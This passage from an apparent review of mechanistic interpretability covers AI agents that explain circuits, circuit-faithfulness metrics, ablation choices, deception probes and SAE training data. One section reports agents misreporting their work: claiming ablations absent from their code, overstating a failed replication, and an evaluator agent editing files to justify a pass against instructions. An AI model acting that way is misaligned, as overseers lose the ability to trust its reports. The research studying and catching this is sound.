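| Names, Pythia 160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Box tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both systems beat random grouping in every case but usually fell well short of the human experts. This gap is more informative than the judge's scores because the test measures how the model behaves. But the test scores only the grouping, so an agent that put the three name movers together and called them verb detectors would not lose any points. Haklay and colleagues describe the test as a proof of concept.

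### Circuits with known answers

Another way to avoid doubtful and memorised answers is to use circuits whose parts have roles known by construction. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, assembled 84 such circuits into a benchmark called AgenticInterpBench. Each circuit comes from a short program, such as one that sorts a list or flags spam words, that earlier researchers had converted into a small transformer. They then retrained the transformer so that its weights look more natural. Khan and colleagues traced each of the circuits' 163 components back to the line of the program it carries out, which gave them a correct description of its role.

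For example, one model reads a sequence of letters and outputs, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". An MLP block in the first layer marks each "x", and an attention head in the second layer averages the marks.

Their agent, HyVE (for "Hypothesize, Validate, Explain"), follows the cycle closely. For each component it plans and runs an observation, writes a hypothesis, then plans and runs an intervention to test it. If the test refutes the hypothesis, it tries again, up to three times. At the end, it assigns each component to one of five categories, describes its role and infers what the whole circuit is for. Two language models graded the descriptions and the inferred tasks, and Khan and colleagues kept the lower grade:

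| Model running HyVE | Correct category | Description quality (0–1) | Correct task | Code ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The category scores somewhat overstate how well the agents did. Of the 163 components, 72 belong to a single category, so an agent that always chose it would score 44%. The description scores better indicate how useful the explanations are, and the highest is only 0.59.

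The three stronger models rarely made mistakes when forming hypotheses. In a sample of 17 components, people rated how well each hypothesis followed from the observations, and these models averaged 1.94 out of 2. They had more trouble testing the hypotheses. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but nearly half of its code failed, often because of mistakes with array dimensions. Claude's code nearly always ran, but its tests were less likely to show whether a hypothesis was right.

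Khan and colleagues also ran HyVE without the testing stage. The share of tasks it identified correctly fell by 14 percentage points with Gemini, 10 with Claude, 3 with GPT-5.4 and 1 with Qwen. Testing helped, but most of the correct answers didn't depend on it, which may be why Haklay and colleagues' agent did no better than a single prompt.

An agent can also get the right answer without experimenting on the model. On 31 of the tasks, the team gave Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, the same materials without HyVE's fixed procedure. It identified as many tasks as HyVE did, but intervened on the model in only 15 of the 31. In 12 it only observed the model, and in the other four it worked out the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the model.

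These circuits average about two components, so Khan and colleagues also tried a ten-component circuit that adds three numbers in Llama 3 8B, a model trained in the ordinary way. Human raters judged eight of Claude's descriptions correct and two partly correct. GPT-5.4 got six right, three partly right and one wrong. Gemini, which had written the best descriptions on the benchmark, got only one right and seven wrong, because it often treated a component whose output resembled the answer as helping to produce it. One circuit isn't enough to rank the three, but Gemini's result shows that a good score on small artificial models doesn't guarantee success on a real one.

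### Grouping features in attribution graphs

The nodes in an attribution graph are features that already have labels, so the remaining work is mostly grouping related features and naming the groups. This can take a researcher one to two hours per graph. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had GPT-5 mini do it for graphs from Gemma 2 2B, for about 5 to 60 cents per graph.

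They tested it on 100 questions like the one about the capital of the state containing Dallas. In 97 graphs, GPT-5 mini found a group for the intermediate step, such as "Texas". Its input included the question, which may well have revealed which step to look for. But suppressing these groups made the correct answer less likely and amplifying them made it more likely, so they did affect the answers of the model being studied. On arithmetic, the groups were too coarse to capture what other researchers had already found. Patel and colleagues suggest this is partly because their method ignores each feature's layer, its position in the text and its connections to other features.

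Automation also makes it practical to look through graphs without a question in mind. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 snippets of Wikipedia, had another model pick out ten, and found two of them interesting. In one, Gemma was given text about a highway that "begins to follow the North" and continued it with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although there was no mention of water in the text, and when Gemma wrote further, it named the Flathead River. Gemma may have been planning ahead, but nobody has yet tested this by intervening.

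### Checking the agents' reports

An agent's report may not match what it did. Chenhao Tan (2025), in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, argued that the bottleneck is now knowing whether to trust agents, rather than getting them to run experiments. Tan's examples include agents that reported ablations when their code contained none.

Tan's group built another agent, MechEvalAgent, to look for such problems. It compares a project's report with its code, reruns the experiments and checks whether the findings hold on new data or another model. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) tested it on 30 research projects, 20 by AI agents and 10 by people.

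In one project, an agent tried to replicate the names circuit. The circuit it found had a logit difference of −4.2% of the full model's, so it scored the wrong name slightly higher than the right one, yet the agent reported that the results strongly supported the hypothesis. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent remembered the original paper's conclusion. In another project, ablating the supposed circuit did less damage than ablating random components.

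Human experts found 87 failures in the 30 projects. MechEvalAgent caught 67 of them and reported 51 others. Overall, it agreed with the experts on more than 80% of the checks, but on only about 45% when it couldn't run the code, so reading a report is a poor substitute for repeating the work. The expert reviews are not a very firm standard, though, because only one expert reviewed each project and all three were members of the team.

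In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, despite instructions not to. Stricter prompts mostly stopped this, but the agent still occasionally changed code it was supposed to run as written.

Barez and colleagues suggest several safeguards for this kind of automated work. People should review a random sample of the explanations, perhaps 5%, without knowing which ones the automated checks have flagged. Researchers should run the system several times, or with different models, and look closely wherever the explanations disagree. They should also test it on components whose role they already know, including some designed to fool it.

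### Newer models

All of these agents ran on models well behind those of December 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. Claude Opus 4.1 dates from 2025, and the models that ran HyVE are also at least a generation old. The agents' coding errors in particular may be a poor guide to what current models can do.

The closest evidence on newer models comes from a simpler task, finding a single feature. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) asked agents to search an SAE with 131,072 latents for the one that best represents a concept such as Portuguese. Kimi K3 scored 65.8 overall and Claude Opus 5 scored 65.4, compared with 85.6 for latents chosen by experts. The agents were nearly as good as the experts at finding latents that fire on the right text (92.9 for the best agent against 98.9), but much worse at finding latents that steer the model towards the concept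 (31.5 against 57.8).

Agents with greater general ability tended to score higher overall (rank correlation 0.8), so the latest models would probably do better. But the agents often misread their own measurements, and the large gap in steering suggests that getting causal evidence was still the hard part, even for models newer than the ones that ran HyVE.

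## How can one tell whether a located circuit is the right one?

If the search for a circuit misses heads that the model relies on, the account of what each head does will be incomplete, however well it fits the heads that were found. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for checking a circuit, and most later work uses or adapts them.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let $M$ be the full model and $C$ the circuit. To run the circuit alone, researchers ablate everything outside it. $F(C)$ is the average logit difference that remains, and $F(M)$ is the average logit difference of the full model. $C\setminus K$ is the circuit with a set of components $K$ ablated as well.

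A circuit is *faithful* if it does about as well as the model, so that this gap is small:

$$|F(M)-F(C)|$$

The full GPT-2 small model had a logit difference of 3.56. The names circuit alone fell short of that by 0.46, so it kept 87% of the model's performance.

A circuit is *complete* if it also responds to damage as the model does. For every $K$ inside the circuit, this gap should be small:

$$|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$$

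Suppose a model contains two separate circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, and either is enough for the task. $C_1$ alone is perfectly faithful. But if researchers ablate all of $C_1$, nothing remains of the supposed circuit, while the rest of the model still performs the task through $C_2$. This large gap in performance shows that $C_1$ is incomplete.

A circuit is *minimal* if every component $v$ matters in at least one situation. For each $v$, there should be some $K$ that makes this difference large:

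$$|F(C\setminus(K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)|$$

The set $K$ is needed because of redundancy. In a circuit made up of $C_1$ and $C_2$, removing part of $C_1$ has no effect unless $C_2$ is also removed.

The names circuit passed the minimality test, although some heads shifted the logit difference by little more than 1% of its original value. Completeness was harder to check, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. When Wang and colleagues ablated random subsets, or whole groups such as the name movers, in both the circuit and the model, the two logit differences stayed close. A greedy search for the worst subsets found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the intact model's logit difference. These subsets mixed heads from several groups and usually had no obvious interpretation.

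Faithfulness alone would also have missed that a smaller circuit, without the backup and negative name movers, was incomplete. The smaller circuit was about as faithful as the full one, but testing random subsets was enough to reveal this simpler problem.

### Scores above 1

To compare circuits across tasks, researchers often normalise the score:

$$\frac{F(C)-F(\varnothing)}{F(M)-F(\varnothing)}$$

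Here $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit, with everything ablated. If the logit difference is 2.2 for the circuit, −1.0 for the empty circuit and 3.0 for the full model, the score is 3.2/4.0 = 0.8. Dividing 2.2 by 3.0 would give 0.73, because it leaves out the empty circuit's baseline of −1.0.

Like the circuit performance ratio described earlier, this score can exceed 1. If dropping the negative name movers raised the circuit's logit difference to 3.8, the score would be 4.8/4.0 = 1.2. When the goal is to describe the model, the extra 0.2 is an error, because the circuit is as far from the model's behaviour as one that scores 0.8. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a score of 3.48 for a circuit in Pythia 70M that handles one type of ambiguous sentence.

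### The choice of ablation changes the verdict

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. They then retested the names circuit, for which Wang and colleagues had replaced the output of each head outside the circuit with its average over prompts containing three unrelated names. The circuit's faithfulness score fell when Miller and colleagues used the output from a single such prompt instead, and when they ablated at every token position rather than only at those the circuit leaves out. It rose when they ablated edges instead of whole heads. When they tested particular edges at particular positions, which was closest to what Wang and colleagues had claimed, the median score was well over 100%.

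The percentage of the full model's logit difference that a circuit recovers also depends on whether researchers average across prompts before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4.0 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3.0 and 1.0. Averaging first gives 2.0/2.25, or 89%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues found that dividing first gives substantially higher scores.

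There often isn't a correct choice of ablation, because the ablation partly determines what the circuit has to do. Replacing activations outside the circuit with their average over similar prompts preserves whatever those prompts have in common, such as the fact that a name comes next. Replacing them with zeros removes that information too, so the circuit must also include the parts that work out that a name is needed.

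Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny model that outputs the fraction of letters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every prompt. Replacing that signal with its value on another prompt changes nothing, so the edge doesn't belong in the circuit under that test. It does belong if the test uses zeros instead, because zeros break the model. ACDC did poorly with counterfactual activations on two tiny models, as described earlier, because Conmy and colleagues compared its circuits with the ones that are correct when activations are replaced with zeros. When Miller and colleagues instead used the correct circuits for the ablation being tested, ACDC and two other methods recovered both perfectly.

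Another problem arises when a method selects edges but researchers test whole components. If a circuit uses three of a head's 200 outgoing edges, a component-level test keeps all 200, including the 197 that the method rejected, while an edge-level test keeps only the three. Only the edge-level test therefore supports a claim about edges. Makou and colleagues compared the two tests on circuits for a copying task in five Pythia models and found that accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher in the component-level test.

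### Averages hide failures

A circuit that scores 150% on half of the prompts and 50% on the other half averages 100% without matching the model on any of them. The names circuit has a similar problem. Miller and colleagues found that the middle half of its scores could span up to 50 percentage points, and that it scored tens of thousands of percent on a few prompts, presumably because the full model's logit difference on those prompts was close to zero.

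*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) looks for the prompts on which a circuit's output differs most from the full model's. The names circuit and the *docstring* circuit, which completes Python documentation, both failed to match their models on ordinary prompts from their own tasks. Researchers should therefore report a circuit's worst cases as well as its average performance.

Matching the model on a single prompt is weak evidence that a circuit is right. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that a ten-edge circuit can match the model on one input by coincidence. Adding more of the right edges may then worsen the match on that input, even though the circuit is getting closer to the model overall.

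### Statistical tests

How close is close enough? Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the criteria into three pass-or-fail tests:

- *Equivalence*: on a random prompt, the circuit and the model should each have about an even chance of doing better than the other.
- *Independence*: once the circuit is ablated, the performance of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
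- *Minimality*: removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that the researchers have added to it.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hard-coded circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Names | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

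The equivalence test is so strict that a circuit whose logit difference was 1% too low on every prompt would fail, because it would never score higher than the model. Passing the equivalence or independence test isn't conclusive either, because it means only that the test found no significant discrepancy, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss one.

The minimality failures are more informative. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the edges from the Greater-Than circuit, and about 20% from the names circuit, with little effect on faithfulness. This is consistent with the earlier result on the names circuit, because Wang and colleagues tested heads rather than edges, and their test required a head to matter only after some others had been removed.

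The two circuits that failed every test were still significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges.

### When the better circuit gets the lower score

An imperfect score would still be useful if it reliably ranked the better of two circuits higher. Geng, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026). They were concerned that ablating everything outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the components inside it, which they call *context distortion*. A circuit might score well because it still works on the altered inputs, rather than because it resembles what the model normally does.

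They gave each circuit two scores. $F$ is its faithfulness on 100 validation prompts, measured as the negative KL divergence from the full model, so higher is better. $Q$ is how often the circuit gives the same answer as the full model on 100 other prompts or, for Greater-Than, how often it gives a valid later year. To compute $Q$, they always replaced signals from outside the circuit with signals from other prompts. For $F$, they used signals from other prompts, averages or zeros.

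Given two circuits of the same size, call the one with the higher $Q$ the better circuit, $B$, and the other the worse, $W$. Faithfulness *misranks* the pair if

$$Q(B)>Q(W) \quad\text{but}\quad F(W)>F(B)$$

Equal size matters because a larger circuit would tend to preserve more behaviour simply by keeping more of the model.

In their first experiment, Geng and colleagues took known circuits for 14 tasks and swapped between one component and 75% of the components for others from outside the circuit, without using a discovery method. Four tasks used circuits that people had found in ordinary trained models, and ten used small models built to contain a known circuit. With signals from other prompts, misranking occurred on all 14 tasks, in 0.7% to 16.3% of pairs. Using zeros instead raised the rate on Greater-Than from 4.4% to 53.4%. In those misranked pairs, the circuit with the higher faithfulness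 score had a $Q$ about 26 percentage points lower on average.

They then ran four discovery methods 30 times on each task and compared circuits that the same method had found. On the four tasks from ordinary models, the misranking rates were:

| Method | Signals from other prompts | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
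| Learned edge masks | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

Changing the metric didn't solve the problem. With signals from other prompts, the overall rate was 18.0% for KL divergence, 16.4% for logit difference and 17.6% for probability difference.

The rates of 13.2% to 24.4% in the first column are less serious than they look. In the misranked pairs, the average loss in $Q$ was between 0.9 and 2.0 percentage points, or about one or two prompts in 100, so many of the pairs were nearly tied. The two scores can also disagree because they measure different things. Suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 55% and "John" 45%. A circuit that gives "Mary" 49% gets the answer wrong with a KL divergence of only 0.007, while one that gives "Mary" 90% gets it right with a divergence of 0.41. A researcher who cares about the whole distribution could reasonably choose the first circuit.

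To test whether context distortion was responsible, Geng and colleagues selected 100 misranked pairs. Each pair differed in $Q$ by at least half a percentage point and was misranked on both sets of prompts. They left the circuits unchanged and restored the full model's signals on some of the connections outside them. For each pair, they tried up to 50 random selections of connections on the validation prompts, then checked the successful ones on the other prompts.

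This reversed the ranking in 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 in which the replacement signals came from other prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections, typically the excluded inputs of a single component, was enough to reverse the ranking. The wrong rankings therefore depended on the replacement signals, sometimes on very few of them.

But 50 attempts per pair give the search many chances to overturn a ranking, especially a near tie, and we would also want to know how often it overturns a correct one. Restored signals can also supply information that the circuit would not have computed itself. Geng and colleagues therefore offer restoration as a diagnosis, not as a new score. They also note that $Q$ measures behaviour, so even the circuit with the higher $Q$ may not be the mechanism the model uses.

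### Many circuits can fit equally well

One can choose the better of two circuits only if they are not equally good. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such ties in networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They ran each circuit as a separate network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret every neuron in those circuits as a logic gate. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler gates, such as "$x$ or $y$, but not both" and "$x$ without $y$, or $y$ without $x$". On average, each circuit had 535.8 interpretations consistent with its activations, for a total of 45,543 explanations of one tiny network.

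Starting from the algorithm didn't settle which explanation was right. Méloux and colleagues took two candidate algorithms and searched the network for places that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps under intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. The number fell as networks had to learn more logic gates at once, up to about four, perhaps because the networks had less spare capacity. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

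XOR has only four possible inputs, so it does very little to constrain an explanation. Language models receive far more varied inputs, which could rule out most alternative explanations. Méloux and colleagues accept that their result might not carry over to language models, but argue that someone would have to show why.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found similar ambiguity in GPT-2. They searched for one circuit for the names task, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and both chose the right name every time, but they shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges in either circuit. Two random circuits of those sizes would share about 46.

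Part of the explanation is that choosing the right name is an easy test. Chen and colleagues also found a circuit of three edges that was right 86.7% of the time when they replaced everything else with zeros. It runs from the input through the first MLP block to the values of head 10.7, a negative name mover, and then to the output. With nothing feeding its queries or keys, head 10.7 should attend equally to every token, and so lower the logit of "John", which appears twice, more than that of "Mary", which appears once. If so, the circuit gets the answer by counting names, which is not the method Wang and colleagues found in the full model.

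A stricter training target gave more consistent circuits. The lowest overlap between two runs of Edge Pruning was 6% when Chen and colleagues trained it only to pick the right name, and 34% when they trained it to match the model's full set of probabilities, which is still far from a unique circuit. Makou and colleagues also got different circuits from repeated runs under the same conditions, although the circuits were functionally interchangeable. They suggest keeping only the edges that most runs select. *CircuitKIT* now includes stability across runs among its six measures of a circuit, along with a comparison against random subgraphs of the same size.

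### Guarantees

All of these tests use a finite sample of prompts, so a circuit might fail on the next one. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use mathematical verification to rule this out within a chosen region. Let $f_G(z)$ be the full network's output on input $z$, and $f_C(z)$ the circuit's output with everything else fixed at chosen values. Their first guarantee is that

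$$\lVert f_C(z)-f_G(z)\rVert\le\delta$$

for every $z$ within a distance $\epsilon$ of some reference inputs. To prove it, they join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. A verifier, a program that calculates bounds on a network's outputs, then checks that the two outputs can never differ by more than $\delta$. A second guarantee fixes the input and covers every replacement signal that inputs in the region could produce. This deals with one of the objections to ablation, that the result depends on which replacement values the researcher happened to sample.

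Hadad and colleagues also distinguish four grades of minimality. Take a toy network of six components that compute $x_2$, $x_1$, $x_1$, $x_1\oplus x_2$, $x_1\oplus x_2$ and 0, where $\oplus$ is XOR. The network combines all six by XOR, and everything cancels except $x_2$. Calling the components $v_1$ to $v_6$, the grades from weakest to strongest are:

| Grade | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
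| Quasi-minimal | Removing some component breaks the circuit | $v_1,v_2,v_3,v_4,v_5$ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it | $v_1,v_2,v_3$ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any set of components breaks it | $v_2,v_4$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit is smaller | $v_1$ |

In the second row, removing $v_2$ or $v_3$ alone breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves $v_1$, which works. A search that removes one component at a time can therefore stop at a circuit three times as large as necessary.

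The guarantees hold only for the chosen region, tolerance and network, and Hadad and colleagues demonstrated them on small image classifiers, not language models. Different mechanisms can also satisfy the same guarantee. The circuits in the last two rows both match the toy network on every possible input, but one reads $x_2$ directly and the other calculates it from two components.

### A hard case: in-context learning

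These problems all arise in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, November 2026). Gao and Gao gave language models a list of sentences with arbitrary labels, such as "foo" after pleasant sentences and "bar" after unpleasant ones, then a new sentence to label. In their account, Qwen3-4B uses the labels as a memory. About 20 attention heads record at each label what kind of sentence came before it. At the new sentence, about 90 "reader" heads find the labels that followed similar sentences and copy them. Other heads, called "brakes", make the model less likely to choose the label it saw most recently.

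To test the account, they kept the named heads and replaced the output of every other head with its output on a comparable prompt. The score is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. Working from the differences they report, the results for two kinds of label were:

| Heads kept | Labels such as "foo" | Labels such as "zorp" |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,152 | 0.55 | 1.14 |
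| None | −0.14 | 0.19 |
| 79 named heads | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| 189 named heads | 1.44 | 2.40 |

Gao and Gao report that keeping 79 heads gives about 60% of the full score. The normalised formula gives 59% for the first kind of label and 51% for the second. A random set of about the same size did no better than keeping no heads, so it clearly matters which heads are kept, but the 79 leave much of the score unexplained.

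Gao and Gao later added 110 heads that mattered when the labels were meaningful words. The resulting 189 heads outperformed the intact model, with a normalised score of about 2.3. They conclude that the circuit is complete within the layers where the mechanism operates. The evidence supports this well as a claim that these heads are enough to produce the answer. But by Wang and colleagues' definition of faithfulness, the 189 heads match the model less closely than no heads at all. For the first kind of label, the gap is 0.89 with the 189 heads and 0.69 with none. This is probably because many of the omitted heads suppress the answer, so the circuit does the task better than the model but reflects the model's actual confidence less accurately.

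The results again depended on the choice of replacement. When Gao and Gao used averages over ordinary text, the named heads did no better than random ones. An early version of the test also mixed prompts with different pairs of labels, which shifted some results by as much as the intact model's whole score. They replaced heads only at the final position, where the model answers, so the test relies on the memory having already formed. Their evidence for how it forms comes from separate patching experiments.

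The circuit isn't minimal in any simple sense. Removing any one head changed the score by at most 0.14, while removing 20 reader heads together lowered it by 0.74. Removing 20 random heads from the same layers had almost no effect. Gao and Gao did not run Wang and colleagues' version of the minimality test, which allows for heads that matter only once others have been removed. But no head directly adds more than 0.2 to the score, so an answer with a margin of 1.3 needs at least seven of them. Because the behaviour is spread so widely, Gao and Gao describe groups of heads, and the directions those groups read and write, instead of listing individually indispensable heads.

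## How does the choice of dataset change what is found?

Gao and Gao enlarged their circuit for in-context learning when they included prompts whose labels were meaningful words, even though the task was the same and only the wording had changed. It therefore makes sense to treat the dataset as part of the hypothesis. For example, the claim that a circuit picks the right name is about sentences like the ones tested, and researchers can check how far it holds beyond them.

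### Confounds in labelled examples

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) examines how confounds mislead probes that predict from a model's activations whether its answer is true. The researchers asked three models questions such as whether the Earth is round, both with system prompts (instructions that come before the conversation) like "You are a staunch flat-earther" and with an ordinary assistant prompt. They collected 8,916 answers, with false ones from the personas and true ones from the assistant.

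On Llama 3.3 70B, most existing probes distinguished true answers from false ones well, with AUCs of 0.86 to 0.94. But a probe could get a perfect score just by detecting the persona prompt. To rule this out, the team put the same persona prompt before both kinds of answer. The AUC of one probe, which reads the model's activation as it replies to the question "Did you lie?", then fell from 0.90 to 0.33. This is worse than guessing and means the probe tended to rate the false answers as more truthful than the true ones.

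Under a flat-earther prompt, the false answer is the one the model is more likely to give, and also the one that follows the instruction. In ordinary training data, it is usually the true answer that has both properties. To find out which properties the probes relied on, the team built three test sets in which truth conflicts with one of them:

- *Likelihood*: worked examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so the model is more likely to give one.
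- *Persona belief*: the prompt describes a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13.
- *Compliance*: the prompt asks for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the instruction, while the false one, "[11]", follows it.

The table gives AUCs for some of the probes:

| What the probe was trained on | Separate prompts | Same persona prompt | Compliance test |
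|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| True and false statements | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| The team's own data | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The probe in the fourth row had by far the most training data, about 130,000 responses, and did worst on compliance. More data doesn't help if all of it contains the same confound.

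The team trained its own probe on simple true and false statements, plus questions for which the system prompt tells the model to answer incorrectly, so the true answer is disobedient and unlikely. These questions make up a third of the training data, and a probe that relied on compliance would get them wrong. Because the team designed the data to remove this confound, the probe's perfect score on compliance is unsurprising, and its score with a shared persona prompt is better evidence. Other confounds probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly on all three special test sets but scored 0.17 when the answers shared a persona prompt.

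Researchers train many deception probes using a pair of instructions, one asking for honesty and one for deception. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of pair explained 70.6% of the variance in the probes' performance. A single general-purpose probe improved AUC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108. The second figure is optimistic because the team chose the probes after seeing the results. However, their tests on synthetic data suggest that similar gains are possible when the type of deception is known in advance. They recommend deciding which type to look for before building the probe.

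### The BERT neuron

Unlabelled text can mislead researchers too. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) collected the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in the last layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia began with dates, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and bags. Anyone who looked at only one of these collections would have found a convincing label for the neuron, but it would not have fit the other two.

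Two annotators examined sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets were top examples and which were random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top examples for neurons, compared with 14% of the random sets. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four datasets. But the annotators also agreed on a pattern in 82% of the sets of top examples for randomly chosen directions. A clear pattern in the top examples is therefore poor evidence that the model uses a direction to represent whatever those examples share.

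Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to the geometry of BERT's activations. Each dataset occupies its own region of activation space, and sentences that are close together there tend to be similar. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore often resemble one another within a dataset but differ between datasets. Similarly, the northernmost villages in Norway are Arctic, while those in Australia are tropical.

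Some patterns did hold in more than one collection. In novels, the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily as a given neuron's activation increased in 27% of the cases tested. This happened in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages in only 7% of cases. Later researchers have tried to avoid depending on one dataset by mixing their sources. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) checks that the top prompts for each neuron come from at least two parts of The Pile, a training corpus assembled from many smaller ones. The check is easy to adopt, but it covers only a neuron's strongest activations.

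### The text an SAE learns from

An SAE also depends on the text whose activations it was trained to reconstruct. In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE for Qwen 2.5 7B on educational web pages. It explained 72% of the variance on similar text but only 46% on Russian text. A researcher who used this SAE to study how the model handles Russian would have missed a great deal, even if every latent had an accurate label.

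The team then trained 1,024 extra latents on Russian text to predict what the original SAE had left out, $e = h-\hat h$, where $h$ is the activation and $\hat h$ its reconstruction. The sum of the two outputs explained 73% of the variance on Russian text, and the score on general text did not change. When the team replaced the model's activations with these summed reconstructions, the model's prediction loss on Russian text was 2.1, down from 4.7 with the original SAE alone.

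The choice of text seems to matter more than this method. On United Nations debates, the method raised the variance explained from 69% to 77%, but adding ordinary new latents trained on the debates did equally well. Retraining the whole SAE on the debates raised the variance explained there to 85% but lowered it on general text from 72% to 52%.

Researchers can also train an SAE on a single subject from the start. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs on 195,000 medical questions and answers. These SAEs explained about 15–20% more of the variance than Gemma Scope SAEs of the same size, and learned latents for concepts such as infectious mononucleosis. Part of the gain may come from the questions' uniform format, which leaves less for the SAE to learn. O'Neill and colleagues argue that a general SAE has to use its limited latents on common patterns.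 They cite an Anthropic SAE with 34 million latents that had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the language model itself could list them all.

Two SAEs will have different latents even when they are trained on the same text. Paulo and Belrose found that such pairs shared well under half of their latents. Before attributing a missing latent to the training text, researchers should therefore train several SAEs on each text and check that SAEs trained on different texts share fewer latents than SAEs trained on the same text. They should also use the same SAE design throughout, because TopK SAEs vary more from one random start to another than SAEs trained with the older penalty on total strength.

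The amount of text also matters. According to *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an SAE can reconstruct activations well after much less training than is usual, but it needs more training before a second run reliably finds the same features. A good reconstruction score therefore does not mean that the SAE has had enough data.

### Prompts for finding a circuit

In a circuit study, the difference between a prompt and its counterfactual determines which components the search can find. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, used four tasks:

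| Task | Example | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Names | When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | An unrelated name replaces the second "John" |
| Boxes | A list of which object is in which box, then "Box D contains the" | An unused letter replaces the last "D" |
| Addition | 10 + 50 = | 27 + 13 = |
| Sequences | A repeating list of names, cut off before the last one | New names break the repetition |

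As in the original study of the names task, the two prompts in a pair line up token by token. In the boxes task, the two prompts are identical up to the last sentence. The model processes text from left to right, so its activations up to that point are also identical, and swapping them changes nothing. The search can find components that look up box D at the end, but not ones that only recorded its contents earlier. Finding those would require a counterfactual that changes the list.

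Pairs like these are easy to generate from templates and hard to find in ordinary text, but a circuit found with them may be specific to the template. Researchers can partly make up for this by checking individual components on ordinary text afterwards, as Haklay and colleagues did with a supposed previous-token head.

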